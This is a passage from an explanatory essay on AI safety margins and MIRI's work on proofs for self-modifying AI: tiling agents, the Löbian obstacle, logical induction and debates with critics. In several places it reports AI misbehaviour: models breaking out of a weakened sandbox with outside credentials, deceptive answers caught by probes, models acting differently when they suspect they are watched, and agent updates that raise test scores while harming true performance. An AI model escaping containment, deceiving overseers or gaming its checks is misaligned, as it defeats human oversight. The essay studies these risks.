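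Seth and Sankarapu want evaluators to examine the inside of the model as well. They cite research in which linear probes, simple classifiers that read the numbers a model computes internally, caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. They would also have evaluators run experiments that switch off parts of the model, and compare the model before and after safety training. Outside evaluators usually lack the access this requires.

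These results are promising, but they don't yet provide a large margin. A probe that misses one deceptive answer in 100 can reduce the risk by a factor of 100 at most, and it may miss more when the deception is of a kind its designers never tried. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such evidence could be as fragile as the behavioural tests. If it is, they want governments to ask companies for more modest claims.

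### Releasing a model in 2026

AI companies mostly decide which models to release without a numerical limit on the probability of disaster. In November 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, as "low". Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives some of the evidence. In tests inside a sandbox that Anthropic had deliberately weakened, the model used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.

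Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model does what its developers and users intend.

As far as the public can tell, neither decision rests on a safety margin in the engineering sense. A margin needs both an estimated probability of failure and an agreed limit, and "low" gives neither. One reader may take it to mean a 1 in 100 chance, and another a 1 in a million chance. The 3.1 per cent figure measures behaviour in an artificial test, and nobody knows how to convert it into a probability of serious harm after release.

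Testing a model in a weakened sandbox is partly like overloading a bridge. A model that usually stays inside a sandbox that is easy to leave may be even less likely to leave a strong one, which is a sensible reason to run the test. But the inference is reliable for bridges because a lighter load is always easier to bear. It is less reliable for a model, which may encounter situations after release that prompt it to leave in ways the test did not.

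OpenAI's decision is better evidence that a company's standards can have consequences. A limit that never stops a release would be worthless, and this one delayed a valuable product. Engineers would also want to know how far the model fell short of passing. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the next model to pass does so comfortably or barely.

A made-up number would be worse than an honest "low", because it would suggest knowledge that nobody has. For common harms, though, companies could already replace "low" with numbers by publishing how many independent trials they ran, how many ended in harm, the upper limit this puts on the rate of harm, and the rate they would accept. Kaur examined nine public documents about frontier models and found only one result that gave exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials.

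For catastrophic harms, a company will need evidence other than tests of the model's behaviour. The waterworks could fit a mechanical limiter that prevents the dosing pump from adding too much chlorine, whatever commands the AI sends. Thousands of similar limiters may already be in service, with records of how often they fail, and engineers could also prove a bound on the risk from the controller behind the limiter. The company would have a real margin against an overdose, even if it knew very little about the AI's goals. A general assistant has no single pump to limit, so its developer has to find a comparable barrier for each kind of serious harm or rely on much weaker evidence about the model itself.

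## Why did MIRI study proofs about self-modifying AI?

MIRI's early researchers expected a powerful AI to rewrite its own software many times, with each version designing the next. A safety margin depends on evidence about a particular system, and such an AI would soon become a different system. The researchers turned to proofs because they feared that small risks would otherwise accumulate until the AI had lost its original goals.

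### A billion rewrites

Yudkowsky gave a short version of the argument in January 2013, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute (SI). He was replying to Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala's criticism of its plans in *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* (2013). He wrote that an AI might modify itself a billion times. If each modification carries a separate chance of distorting its goals, the AI will almost certainly end up with the wrong ones.

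The arithmetic is the same as for the hourly risks at the waterworks. If each rewrite corrupts the goals with probability p, however well the earlier ones went, the probability of at least one corruption in n rewrites is

`1 − (1 − p)^n`

For a billion rewrites, this gives:

| Chance of corruption per rewrite | Expected number of corruptions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | Almost exactly 100 per cent |
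| 1 in a billion | 1 | 63 per cent |
| 1 in ten billion | 0.1 | 9.5 per cent |
| 1 in a trillion | 0.001 | 0.1 per cent |

Yudkowsky wrote that any independent chance of this kind adds up to nearly 1. The last two rows show that this is too strong, because a small enough chance per rewrite still gives a small total after a billion rewrites. But testing could hardly show that the chance is that small. By the rule of three, showing that a rewrite goes wrong less than once in ten billion times would take 30 billion independent trials without a failure.

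### Why he thought proof suited the problem

One reason was that a computer chip does almost exactly what its design prescribes, so a mathematical model can describe an AI's rewrite of its own code much better than it could describe the pipes under a city. Yudkowsky also wrote in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 post, that he didn't think statistical tests were suitable for rewrites that could be catastrophic. A new version might get an excellent average score on a set of test problems even though the rewrite had damaged the code that represents its goals.

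The other reason was that long proofs are no riskier than short ones. MIRI quotes his 2005 remark that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. In 2013 he said, more carefully, that the axioms have to be true, since a consistent system can still prove false statements.

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the AI's axioms or proof checker contain a serious mistake. If the AI proves that every rewrite preserves its goals, the chance that it has relied on a faulty proof is at most 1 in 1,000 after the first rewrite. The chance is still at most 1 in 1,000 after a billion rewrites, because every proof relies on the same axioms and checker, so the rewrites share a single risk instead of each adding a separate one.

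The hardware is a weak point in this argument. Attacks like rowhammer can alter a chip's memory, and a chip that runs for years will also have occasional random errors. Engineers can make such errors very rare by storing extra copies of the data and comparing them, but the remaining chance of error accumulates over time.

Yudkowsky also changed his view of how much depended on proof. In a December 2008 post, reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), he described a mind that could modify itself "with deterministic precision" and called this the only way he could see to create a Friendly AI. By 2013 he suggested only that something like proof might be appropriate for certain kinds of rewrite at some stages of development.

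### Do the risks really add up?

The formula assumes that the chance of corruption is the same at every rewrite. A commenter on Yudkowsky's 2013 post pointed out that the chance might fall with each one. If the first rewrite has a 1 in 100 chance of going wrong, the second 1 in 1,000, the third 1 in 10,000 and so on, the total chance of corruption never exceeds about 1.1 per cent.

The chance has to fall quickly, though. Suppose it is 1 in 100 for the first rewrite, 1 in 200 for the second, 1 in 300 for the third and so on. The thousandth rewrite is a thousand times safer than the first, but the total risk after a billion rewrites is about 19 per cent and still rising. Another commenter asked what would make the risk fall at all. An AI might get better at checking its work as it becomes more capable, but its rewrites would probably become harder to check too.

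Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, suggested using a martingale, which is related to the score used earlier to bound the chlorine risk. Suppose someone could give each version of the AI a quality score between 0 and 1, where 0 means permanent failure. If the first version scores 0.99 and no rewrite lowers the score on average, the average never falls below 0.99. Since no score can be higher than 1, the chance that the AI ever fails permanently is at most 1 per cent.

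Benja Fallenstein, who worked on these problems at MIRI, replied that this mostly restates the problem, because nobody had said what the score would measure. Steinhardt thought the restatement was useful anyway. It suggests that the AI should take a risk only if it expects to learn enough to reduce later risks by at least as much. Fallenstein's objection is fair, but it also applies to proof, since a proof that a rewrite preserves a goal needs a definition of the goal.

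Paul Christiano helped refine MIRI's first paper on self-modification, but he disputes most of these premises in Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*. He thinks it is misleading to talk about billions of changes, because the relevant number is in the tens. Once AI does most of the work of designing AI, ten improvements of 30 per cent each make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then the original design is obsolete. With 30 changes and a 1 in 1,000 chance of corruption each time, the total risk is about 3 per cent.

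Each of those improvements would combine many small changes. One could try to apply the formula to these instead, but Christiano replies that failures of related changes are highly correlated. Ordinary software releases also contain many small changes, and although they often have bugs, they fail less often than multiplying thousands of separate risks would suggest.

Christiano also expects people to have a chance to recover from mistakes, because an earlier version of the AI can watch its successor at work. The dangerous kind of bug leaves the program working almost as intended but changes its aim and gives it a reason to hide the change. He thinks a bug this specific is much easier to avoid than bugs in general.

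That is plausible for conventional software but less reassuring for today's language models. The UK AI Security Institute found that these models often suspect they are being tested. An earlier version learns less from watching a successor that behaves differently when watched.

### Leaving the problem to the AI

Christiano's more basic objection is that a capable AI would handle self-modification without any special theory. Suppose an AI shares people's values and estimates things as well as they do. To decide whether to build a successor, it has to estimate how good the world would be with that successor in it, and by assumption it does this as well as people would. If a rewrite is too risky, the AI will see that and won't go ahead.

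He concludes that researchers will probably solve the problem on the way to human-level AI, or can safely leave it to such an AI afterwards. The remaining danger is that a cautious AI rejects so many changes to itself that less careful competitors overtake it. Christiano accepts this but doubts that working on the problem years in advance would help much.

Christiano's argument depends on the first AI sharing people's values and judging risks accurately, and building such an AI is most of what safety researchers are trying to do. If the AI's values are slightly wrong, it may carefully preserve the wrong ones. But if the assumption holds, Christiano is right that self-modification needs no separate solution. His argument also gives researchers a reason to work on the first AI's values before working on proofs about its successors.

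### Layers of imperfect safety

Fox and Sotala were more concerned about the race to build AI. They thought developers willing to use messy, imperfect methods would probably finish before anyone with a complete theory, so they would need imperfect safety measures. They compared a 10 per cent chance of complete safety with a 40 per cent chance of measures that work 40 per cent of the time. The first gives a 10 per cent chance of a good outcome and the second gives 16 per cent.

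They also pointed out that a safety proof might be wrong and that any real implementation would involve compromises, so even an AI designed from a proven theory would need other protections, such as confinement. They conceded that if the first general AI was certain to improve itself explosively soon after its creation, working on pure theory would be right even with a low chance of success, but they didn't think anyone knew that this would happen.

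Yudkowsky replied that he had seen many ideas that sounded as if they had a 40 per cent chance of working, but that he knew had no chance. He argued that a designer who is content with 40 per cent won't examine the design closely enough to discover that it won't work. He advised people to isolate a smaller problem and solve it in a way that lets them know they have solved it.

He did see some value in extra layers. A tripwire that shuts the AI down when it starts looking for ways to deceive its programmers might reveal an unsafe design early enough for them to abandon it. But he objected to fixing the detected fault and carrying on as if the design were safe.

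The numbers don't settle this disagreement. If the chance of achieving partial safety is really 20 per cent rather than 40, Fox and Sotala's strategy gives 8 per cent, which is lower than the figure for the theory. Yudkowsky's zeros rest on his own judgement, and he didn't show that the ideas would fail. But the forecast about the race was right, since companies now sell general AI systems whose safety depends on imperfect layers of protection. The point about wrong proofs also stands, because a single mistake in the axioms could invalidate all billion proofs at once. An AI that relies on those proofs therefore needs a safeguard that doesn't depend on them.

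### An agent that can't approve its own copy

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied one of these smaller problems in their paper on "tiling agents", which Yudkowsky released as a draft in 2013. An agent tiles if it is willing to build a successor with the same goals, which is willing to build another, and so on, like tiles repeating across a floor. The simplest agents in the paper act only when they have proved that the action meets their goal.

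Imagine that version 1 of the waterworks AI opens a valve only if it has proved, from a fixed set of axioms, that opening it is safe. It is considering whether to replace itself with version 2, which is faster but has the same axioms and follows the same rule. A person would probably approve the change by reasoning like this:

1. Version 2 opens a valve only if it has proved that opening it is safe.
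2. Whatever the axioms prove is true.
3. So version 2 opens a valve only if opening it is safe.

Version 1 can prove the first step by examining version 2's code. It can't prove the second, because of a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. Under Löb's theorem, any system of axioms that covers basic arithmetic can prove "if P has a proof in this system, then P is true" only when it can also prove P itself.

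To see why, let P be "it is safe to open valve 12", and suppose the system can prove that if P has a proof, P is true. Gödel's methods make it possible to write a sentence S that refers to itself:

S: "If S has a proof, then P is true."

The argument then goes as follows.

1. Suppose S has a proof. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that S has one. P follows from these two facts, so P has a proof too. The system can carry out this reasoning itself, and so can prove that if S has a proof, P has one.
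2. By assumption, the system can prove that if P has a proof, P is true.
3. Together, these show that if S has a proof, P is true. But this is exactly what S states, so the system has now proved S.
4. Since S has a proof, and the system can verify this, P follows.

The same argument applies to every valve. If version 1 could prove that its axioms are trustworthy about every valve, it could prove that every valve is safe to open, including one with a repair crew in the pipe behind it. Sound axioms can't prove that a dangerous valve is safe, so version 1 can't take the second step. It therefore can't approve version 2 by this reasoning, even if version 2 is an exact copy. MIRI's researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. Unlike the halting problem, it arises even for a single program whose code version 1 knows completely.

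Version 1 could avoid the second step by predicting every decision version 2 will make and proving each one safe, but that would mean doing all of version 2's thinking in advance, and version 2 is being built to find answers version 1 can't. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff therefore require an agent to be able to trust a successor without predicting its actions, which they call the Vingean principle.

### Ways around the obstacle

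A system can prove that a weaker system is trustworthy, so version 1 could approve a successor with fewer axioms. That successor could approve only a still weaker one. If the AI starts with 100 levels of axioms and loses one at each rewrite, it can't approve any more successors after 100 rewrites.

The tiling paper improves on this with two constructions. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes each as an endless sequence of agents in which every agent can prove that it is right to switch on the next one, and none falls below a reasoning power fixed at the start. So the obstacle can be avoided in principle, but according to the tiling paper's abstract, its technical methods only partly resolve the underlying puzzle. The tiling paper also leaves open how an agent that reasons with probabilities should approve successors.

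The obstacle also affects other models of rational agents. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which economists and computer scientists use to model rational agents, become inconsistent when the agents can reason about themselves in this way. It proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

Yudkowsky admitted that the tiling paper was very far from describing how a realistic AI would work. He compared it to describing how a computer with unlimited power could play perfect chess. Such a description isn't enough to build a chess program, but somebody who can't give one is confused about the game. A commenter replied that there might be ten billion equally likely designs for advanced AI, so work on one of them would probably be irrelevant. Yudkowsky answered that useful ideas carry over from one design to another, as they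 do in the rest of computer science.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objected that recent successes had come from statistical learning instead of logic. It added that an agent's proofs about its environment are no more reliable than statistics, because they depend on assumed probabilities. The second objection is right about proofs involving pumps or people. It is weaker against proofs about the AI's own code, which are closer to pure mathematics and were the main kind MIRI wanted.

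### From proofs to probabilities

The agents in the tiling paper were certain of what they had proved and assigned no probabilities to other statements. A more realistic reasoner needs to estimate how likely a mathematical statement is to be true before it has a proof, for example when it must decide whether a rewrite is safe and has no time left to prove it. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI published *Logical Induction*, which describes a program that assigns probabilities to such statements and improves them the longer it runs.

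Its central theorem treats the probabilities as prices in a market. Suppose the program keeps giving distant digits of pi a 20 per cent chance of being 7. A trader who notices that only about a tenth of the digits are 7s could sell tickets at 20 pence each that pay £1 if a particular digit is a 7, and would gain about 10 pence per ticket on average. Under the theorem, no trader whose strategy a computer can calculate reasonably fast can make unlimited profits from the program's prices while risking only a limited amount. The program must therefore eventually stop making mistakes that such a trader could exploit.

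The theorem also implies that the program learns what its own probabilities are and comes to trust its later estimates. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this, because the program never has to prove that everything it believes is true. This self-trust made logical induction a promising foundation for a theory of agents that modify themselves.

It is only a foundation, because the program is far too slow to use, the theorem doesn't limit how long the program may take to correct a mistake, and estimating probabilities is different from choosing actions. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* page, which collects work on the problem, lists a later post called "Logical Inductor Tiling and Why it's Hard".

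Garrabrant and Abram Demski, also at MIRI, placed this work in a wider programme in *Embedded Agency* (2019), which began as a series of posts in 2018. *Embedded Agency*, which proves no major new theorem, explains that standard theories treat an agent as if it were outside the world, like someone playing a video game. A real AI is a small part of the world it is trying to understand, and it can alter itself as well as its surroundings.

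*Embedded Agency* divides the resulting problems into four groups. An agent has to make decisions although its own decision-making is part of the world, and it has to model a larger world that contains it. It has to build successors that keep its goals even if they are more intelligent, and tiling belongs to this group. It also has to prevent its own parts from pursuing goals of their own. Demski and Garrabrant hoped to find better basic concepts of what an agent is, because they thought researchers were working with the wrong ones. They weren't predicting that AI developers would write their systems in formal logic.

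### When an AI has no reason to change itself

Agents that weigh probabilities and outcomes may have less trouble with self-modification than agents that wait for proofs. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) proves that an optimal agent will make essentially no changes to its goals or decision rules if its designers choose the right way for it to value the future. Roughly, the agent has to judge the future by its present goals and foresee how a changed version of itself would behave, and the changed version will then usually look worse. According to the paper, designers who overlook self-modification are likely to choose a faulty way for the agent to value the future.

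Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch similar results in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Their first theorem concerns an agent that chooses a complete policy, which is a plan for every possible situation. Suppose the waterworks AI could either rewrite itself to refuse a bribe next week or simply plan to refuse it. If the outcome depends only on how the AI behaves, the two options are worth the same, so a rewrite never looks better than a plan with the same effect.

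The theorem is easy to prove, but Demski and colleagues find it unsatisfying. An agent that makes all its decisions at the start never has to trust a later version of itself, and no real AI could plan for every situation in advance. Demski and colleagues then consider an agent that makes each decision when it arises.

Such an agent can make a worse choice because it expects itself to. In one example, it chooses between a red and a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it expects to press red the other time, it will press red this time too, and it would do better to rewrite itself into an agent that coordinates. The second theorem has to assume that no such situation arises.

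Demski and colleagues say that such theorems are still far from yielding practical advice. Few people seem to be working on them. In *Seeking Collaborators*, Demski describes the project as the study of when one intelligence can trust another, and mentions having no funding for it.

### Rewriting a trained network

In MIRI's argument, the AI's goal was written in code, so a proof could show whether a rewrite of the AI had preserved that goal. Nobody can yet state such a theorem for a neural network, because nobody knows which of its weights represent its goals.

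Training also changes a network's weights many times without any proofs. In the 2013 discussion, a machine-learning student argued that almost any learning is a kind of self-modification. The weight changes don't ruin the network, because training keeps pushing it towards better scores, and later changes usually reverse any that make the scores worse. The failures are therefore neither independent nor permanent. But training corrects only the mistakes that affect the score.

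*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies the danger in agents built on language models, which already propose changes to their own code and prompts. An automated gate, such as a set of tests or another AI, decides whether to accept each change. The paper proves that no gate can always reach a decision, accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs an update that is good if the gate rejects it and bad if the gate accepts it, much like the program used to prove that the halting problem is unsolvable. A gate that decides partly at random has the same limitation.

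Developers can avoid this result by limiting how long each test runs and how many updates the agent may propose. A program can then try every proposal and pick one that improves the test score. However, Moser and colleagues also construct a chain of updates in which every step raises the test score but lowers the true score.

At the waterworks, the test might be a simulation of 30 days. Each update could save a little more electricity by running the pumps harder, which shortens their life from ten years to nine, then to eight. Every update would pass, because no pump wears out within 30 days. A longer simulation would catch this problem but might miss a slower one. The updates all go wrong for the same reason, not through a billion independent accidents, so correlation between failures doesn't always reduce the danger. A shared flaw may be unlikely, but if it is there, every rewrite can make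 things worse. The chain is a mathematical construction, so it shows that drift is possible but not how often it happens.

The premise that a capable AI will want to rewrite itself may be wrong too. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that such an AI would have the same reasons to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear AI, and so would probably avoid creating one. Salib acknowledges exceptions. Some AIs might be able to improve themselves but not to recognise the danger, and others might find a way to ensure that their successors share their goals. Any other AI may well refuse to rewrite itself, but its developer could still train the successor.

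## Did MIRI's strategy rely on formal proof?

Critics have accused MIRI of staking everything on formal proof since at least 2010, and MIRI's staff have denied it for almost as long. Both sides can quote MIRI's own writings, partly because the accusation can mean several things:

1. MIRI promised an outcome proof, a mathematical guarantee that its AI would be good for people.
2. MIRI believed that nobody could build a safe AI without internal-property proofs, such as a proof that the AI's goals survive every rewrite.
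3. MIRI's researchers worked mainly on mathematical logic.
4. MIRI's present strategy depends on somebody finding a proof.

In 2012 and 2013 MIRI's leaders described some kind of proof as indispensable, and for years most of MIRI's research was mathematical. But none of the passages critics usually cite contains a promise of a guarantee, and MIRI's strategy today doesn't depend on proof.

### What Yudkowsky wrote between 2005 and 2008

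The accusation draws on a few phrases. In October 2014, Luke Muehlhauser collected four of them in an addition to his 2013 post explaining what MIRI wanted from proofs.

The oldest statement, from a mailing list in September 2005, is also the clearest. Yudkowsky compared an AI rewriting its own code to designing computer chips. No known program could prove a chip design correct by itself in the age of the universe, but a machine can verify the proof if people supply the right intermediate steps. Yudkowsky hoped that an AI at least as good at deduction as a human mathematician could do the same for its own rewrites. These would be proofs about internal properties, and the AI itself would have to find them. He didn't claim they would provide certainty, because he accepted that the axioms might be inconsistent.

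He was less careful in October 2008. In a blog post he used the phrase "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining it, and in a comment he mentioned a Friendly AI that "(provably correctly) self-improves". The comment is about the AI's rewrites of itself, but the phrase in the post could just as well mean a proof that the AI will do good.

In December 2008 he described the only way he could see to create a Friendly AI, which included "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". "Noncatastrophic" is ambiguous too. Suppose the waterworks AI rewrites itself. It would be a catastrophe if the new version no longer had the chlorine limit among its goals, or if it poisoned people. A proof about the code might rule out the first, but it can't rule out the second, because a sensor might break.

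So readers had some reason to think that Yudkowsky wanted a proof of good behaviour. Muehlhauser wrote in 2013 that he could not find Yudkowsky using the phrase "provably friendly", and that MIRI's staff tried to avoid it because so many people misunderstood it. He added the four passages after a reader pointed them out. None contains the exact phrase "provably friendly", but "provably correct Friendly AI" is close enough that the difference hardly matters.

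### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, who was trying to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), knew MIRI well. In 2008, when MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, it and his company funded his OpenCog project, and for a while he held the title of director of research at the institute. In 2010, after readers of his blog told him that his work would kill everybody, he wrote an essay that appeared on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. The essay described what he called the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea", that developing advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI", or something closely analogous, would very probably end the human race.

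Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for this idea, so he put one together himself:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values might soon drift away from them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, it may well improve itself so quickly that nobody can stop it.
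4. If it wasn't designed to be provably Friendly from the start, the result will very probably not respect people's right to exist.

He found the claim about random minds fairly plausible but doubted the rest. He thought an AI would only gradually become capable of such rapid self-improvement.

Goertzel's version of the idea is stronger than anything in the four passages. In 2005 Yudkowsky hoped for proofs about rewrites, whereas "provably non-dangerous" suggests a proof about what the AI will do to the world. Goertzel saw that the phrase was vague and suggested that it might mean an AI whose safety follows from mathematical arguments and assumptions that some responsible party considers reasonable. That reading is close to what Dalrymple and colleagues later called Guaranteed Safe AI.

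He also doubted that such a proof was feasible, because physicists might revise the laws it relied on and nobody knows how to turn everyday ideas of safety into a precise goal. These objections apply to outcome proofs and hardly affect a proof that a rewrite preserves a goal. But he also suspected that any highly intelligent system with realistic computing power would have to be fundamentally unpredictable, so nobody could prove in advance that it would stay close to its original goal. This objection does affect a proof about rewrites. He may be right, but unpredictability doesn't always prevent a proof. Nobody can predict which buttons a lift's passengers will press, but the proof about the door covers every pattern. Goertzel thought his own design, GOLEM, might offer a route to a provably safe AGI, but it needed far too much computation to be practical.

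Goertzel's essay also shows that MIRI's supporters contributed to its reputation. One commenter told him that going ahead without being 100 per cent sure of safety amounted to "committing the Holocaust". Goertzel thought the commenter probably had no direct connection with MIRI.

Two years later, Goertzel and Pitt's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012) gave a milder account. They wrote that Yudkowsky had discussed designs that were "provably Friendly" in some sense, either by mathematics or by very tight verbal reasoning. They saw three obstacles. The mathematics would need dramatic advances, philosophers have never managed to formalise morality, and a proof that depended on the AI's surroundings would need a formal description of the physical world. They concluded that no guarantee of any kind was achievable and instead proposed ways to improve the odds, such as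 keeping the first stages of self-improvement slow, with people closely involved.

If rigorous verbal reasoning counts as proof, the accusation is much weaker, because nearly everyone who builds something dangerous wants a rigorous argument that it is safe. But the three obstacles are real, and MIRI itself later stressed how hard it is to formalise friendliness.

### The world's largest bet

People had repeatedly asked GiveWell, a charity evaluator, to assess the Singularity Institute. In May 2012 GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* why he wouldn't recommend it to donors. Karnofsky (2012) asks readers to suppose that the institute has built an extremely powerful AI and has a formal argument, which it believes is airtight, that the AI's goals are Friendly. The argument has been checked by 100 of the world's most intelligent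 and relevantly experienced people, and the institute switches the AI on. Karnofsky put the chance of a disastrous outcome at more than 90 per cent.

Karnofsky quoted a comment by Wei Dai, who feared that a proof of safety would contain a mistake or rely on a wrong definition of safety. Dai pointed out that both still happen in cryptography after decades of practice. Karnofsky thought this understated the danger. The definition might match what the programmers intended, but what they intended might be catastrophic in a way nobody had foreseen. Or the goals might be fine but the AI's picture of the world flawed, and the flaw might emerge only after the AI had substantially changed its surroundings. He added that complex plans usually fail when people can't test them and learn from the results, and that switching on such an AI would mean placing "the world's largest bet on a highly complex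 theory" that nobody had tested.

Karnofsky assumed that the institute would act once it had an argument it trusted. Yudkowsky replied within a few weeks, mostly to Karnofsky's separate suggestion that an AI could be a tool that only displays answers. On proof, he complained of being caricatured as fleeing from life's uncertainty into mathematics, a caricature he thought Goertzel might have invented. He wrote that he had repeatedly explained that proving self-modification stable doesn't guarantee safety. In his view, an AI with such a proof "might work", but without any proofs at all, "doom is guaranteed".

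He added that most of the burden of safety lies in "proving the right thing". He wrote that most goals that seem reasonable at first glance would kill everyone, even if the AI provably kept them.

This answers the claim that Yudkowsky promised an outcome proof, but it doesn't refute Karnofsky's argument. Both thought that a flawless proof about the wrong goal would end in disaster, but they disagreed about how likely a careful team was to choose the right one. Yudkowsky argued that human values are complicated but not infinitely so, that an AI could have ways of detecting its designers' errors, and that nobody could know in advance that 100 experts would miss something. A commenter wasn't reassured that the difficulties were finite, and pointed out that someone had recently hacked the Chrome browser by chaining 14 bugs together. Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for his 90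 per cent, and Yudkowsky offered no figure.

Muehlhauser stated MIRI's position most directly in October 2013, when he wrote that no AGI can be provably friendly in the strongest sense, because nobody can be completely certain that a formal definition of friendliness captures everything people care about, or that the proof contains no mistake. He expected friendliness to be harder to define correctly than security, since it involves a great deal of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at. MIRI has explicitly disclaimed an outcome proof since 2013 at the latest, and Yudkowsky had disclaimed certainty in 2005, though the phrases from 2008, read alone, might suggest that MIRI once hoped for more.

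### "It definitely won't work"

The same post offers the best support for the claim that MIRI considered proof necessary. Muehlhauser summed up its message about Friendly AI as "If we prove it correct, it might work" and continued, "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work."

The slogan makes proof necessary but not sufficient. Suppose an AI with a proof has a 30 per cent chance of turning out well, and one without a proof has no chance. Both halves of the slogan are then true, although the AI with the proof will probably fail. MIRI's defenders tend to rely on the first half, and its critics on the second.

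In a footnote, Muehlhauser described a much more modest plan than the slogan suggests. He wrote that MIRI didn't expect to be able to formally verify an entire AGI, and might not need to. Early AGIs might have several layers, with only the top control layer built in a way that allows proofs. For the waterworks, this could mean proving something about the part that approves rewrites and sets goals, but nothing about the network that forecasts demand.

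Yudkowsky's own statement was about self-modification. In his reply to Karnofsky, he thought it unlikely but not impossible that people could build an AI smarter than themselves that didn't improve itself. The problems that come with self-modification would then disappear, he wrote, and his team would put less emphasis on people experienced in the relevant mathematics, though it would still have to solve the other problems. So he thought proofs were necessary for the kind of AI he expected, but not for every conceivable AI.

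Yudkowsky also did not insist on any particular theorem. The Löbian obstacle is the difficulty an AI has in trusting a successor that uses the same axioms. Someone had understood MIRI to believe that people would have to overcome it before they could build a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky answered that it was neither obvious nor certain that working on the obstacle would bring anyone closer to building one, and that people able to build one might resolve the obstacle as a side effect of other work. He thought it was worth studying because it was precise and researchers could find out whether a proof worked.

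With these qualifications, critics are right that MIRI considered proofs necessary in 2012 and 2013. The phrases "doom is guaranteed" and "definitely won't work" imply that proof is a requirement rather than one useful tool among several. The argument behind them, that small risks accumulate over very many rewrites, is a reason to want proofs, but it doesn't show that every AI without one will fail.

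### Did MIRI change its reasons?

In a 2014 LessWrong discussion meant to collect the strongest arguments against MIRI, one participant wrote that MIRI intended to build a provably friendly AI. The participant argued that this would require a formal definition of friendliness and then a proof, and that both were likely to contain errors. Yet all of MIRI's published research seemed to the participant to be about formal proof systems, and none of it about testing, confining an AI, fail-safe mechanisms, or estimating the probability of failure.

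A defender of MIRI replied with a link to Muehlhauser's post and wished people would stop repeating the claim. Another participant read the post's main text and didn't see how it refuted the claim, but eventually found the explicit disclaimer in the seventh footnote.

Someone speaking for MIRI then gave a different reason for the focus on logic. They said logic is expressive enough for building toy models, simple imaginary agents that help researchers see the shape of a new problem, while testing and failure analysis require more knowledge of the system than anyone had about AGI. The tiling agents were one such toy model. Yudkowsky had used first-order logic for them because it has well-developed tools for reasoning about itself, but he had written that it was a poor way to describe most of the world outside a computer chip.

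A critic found this suspicious. He thought MIRI had first justified its work on logic by arguing that people must get a self-improving AI "provably right on the first try", and that after others criticised this reason, MIRI claimed to be doing the same work to gain insight from toy models. He considered the new reason better, but wrote that he doubts the judgement of someone who changes their reasons and concludes that they should carry on exactly as before.

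Someone answered this comment with several quotations from Yudkowsky. In one, he planned to finish his theory of how self-modifying systems should make decisions, implement it and run the AI, "at which point, if all goes well, we Win". A defender of MIRI found nothing in the quotations that called for an AI that was provably right on the first try, and asked where anyone at MIRI had called for one. The defender also found it hard to see what the phrase would mean, since nobody can write a specification that includes the whole universe.

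The quotations are good evidence of a plan to build a world-changing AI from theory with little room for trial and error, but they don't mention proof. The dates also count against the suggestion that MIRI invented its second reason in response to criticism in 2014. Yudkowsky gave both reasons in 2013, when he presented the tiling agents as a way to get less confused about self-modification and also argued that such an AI might need something like proof. The emphasis did change between 2008, when he wrote about proofs as part of the finished AI, and 2014, when MIRI mainly described them as tools for researchers.

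The critic's wider point remains reasonable. No AGI existed to test in 2014, but researchers could also have used toy models to study confinement or layers of safeguards. MIRI's explanation gives a reason to use some logic, but not to devote nearly all of the effort to it.

The discussion also raised a disadvantage that isn't mentioned in MIRI's slogan. If an AI is built to preserve one fixed goal, its owners may be unable to correct it later by telling it to stop doing something. A proof that the goal will survive every rewrite then makes an initial mistake permanent. MIRI's representative didn't claim to have solved this, and wrote only that MIRI wanted a "sufficient guarantee" of friendly behaviour before anyone took an irreversible step. The representative didn't expect that guarantee ever to be a definite proof.

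### Understanding instead of proof

MIRI's 2015 research agenda asked for "a formal understanding" of why a system more intelligent than people should behave well, rather than a proof that it would. Its researchers argued that good results in even extensive tests would not be enough, because such a system might find strategies that its programmers had never imagined. People would also need to understand precisely what problem the system is meant to solve and precisely why that particular system should solve it. Theorists could already study the first question, but the second would have to wait until such systems existed.

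An engineer can have this kind of understanding without a proof. Someone who knows why a bridge stands can state the loads, the strength of the steel and the equations that connect them, and will notice if a design leaves something out. A proof would be one way to confirm parts of that knowledge.

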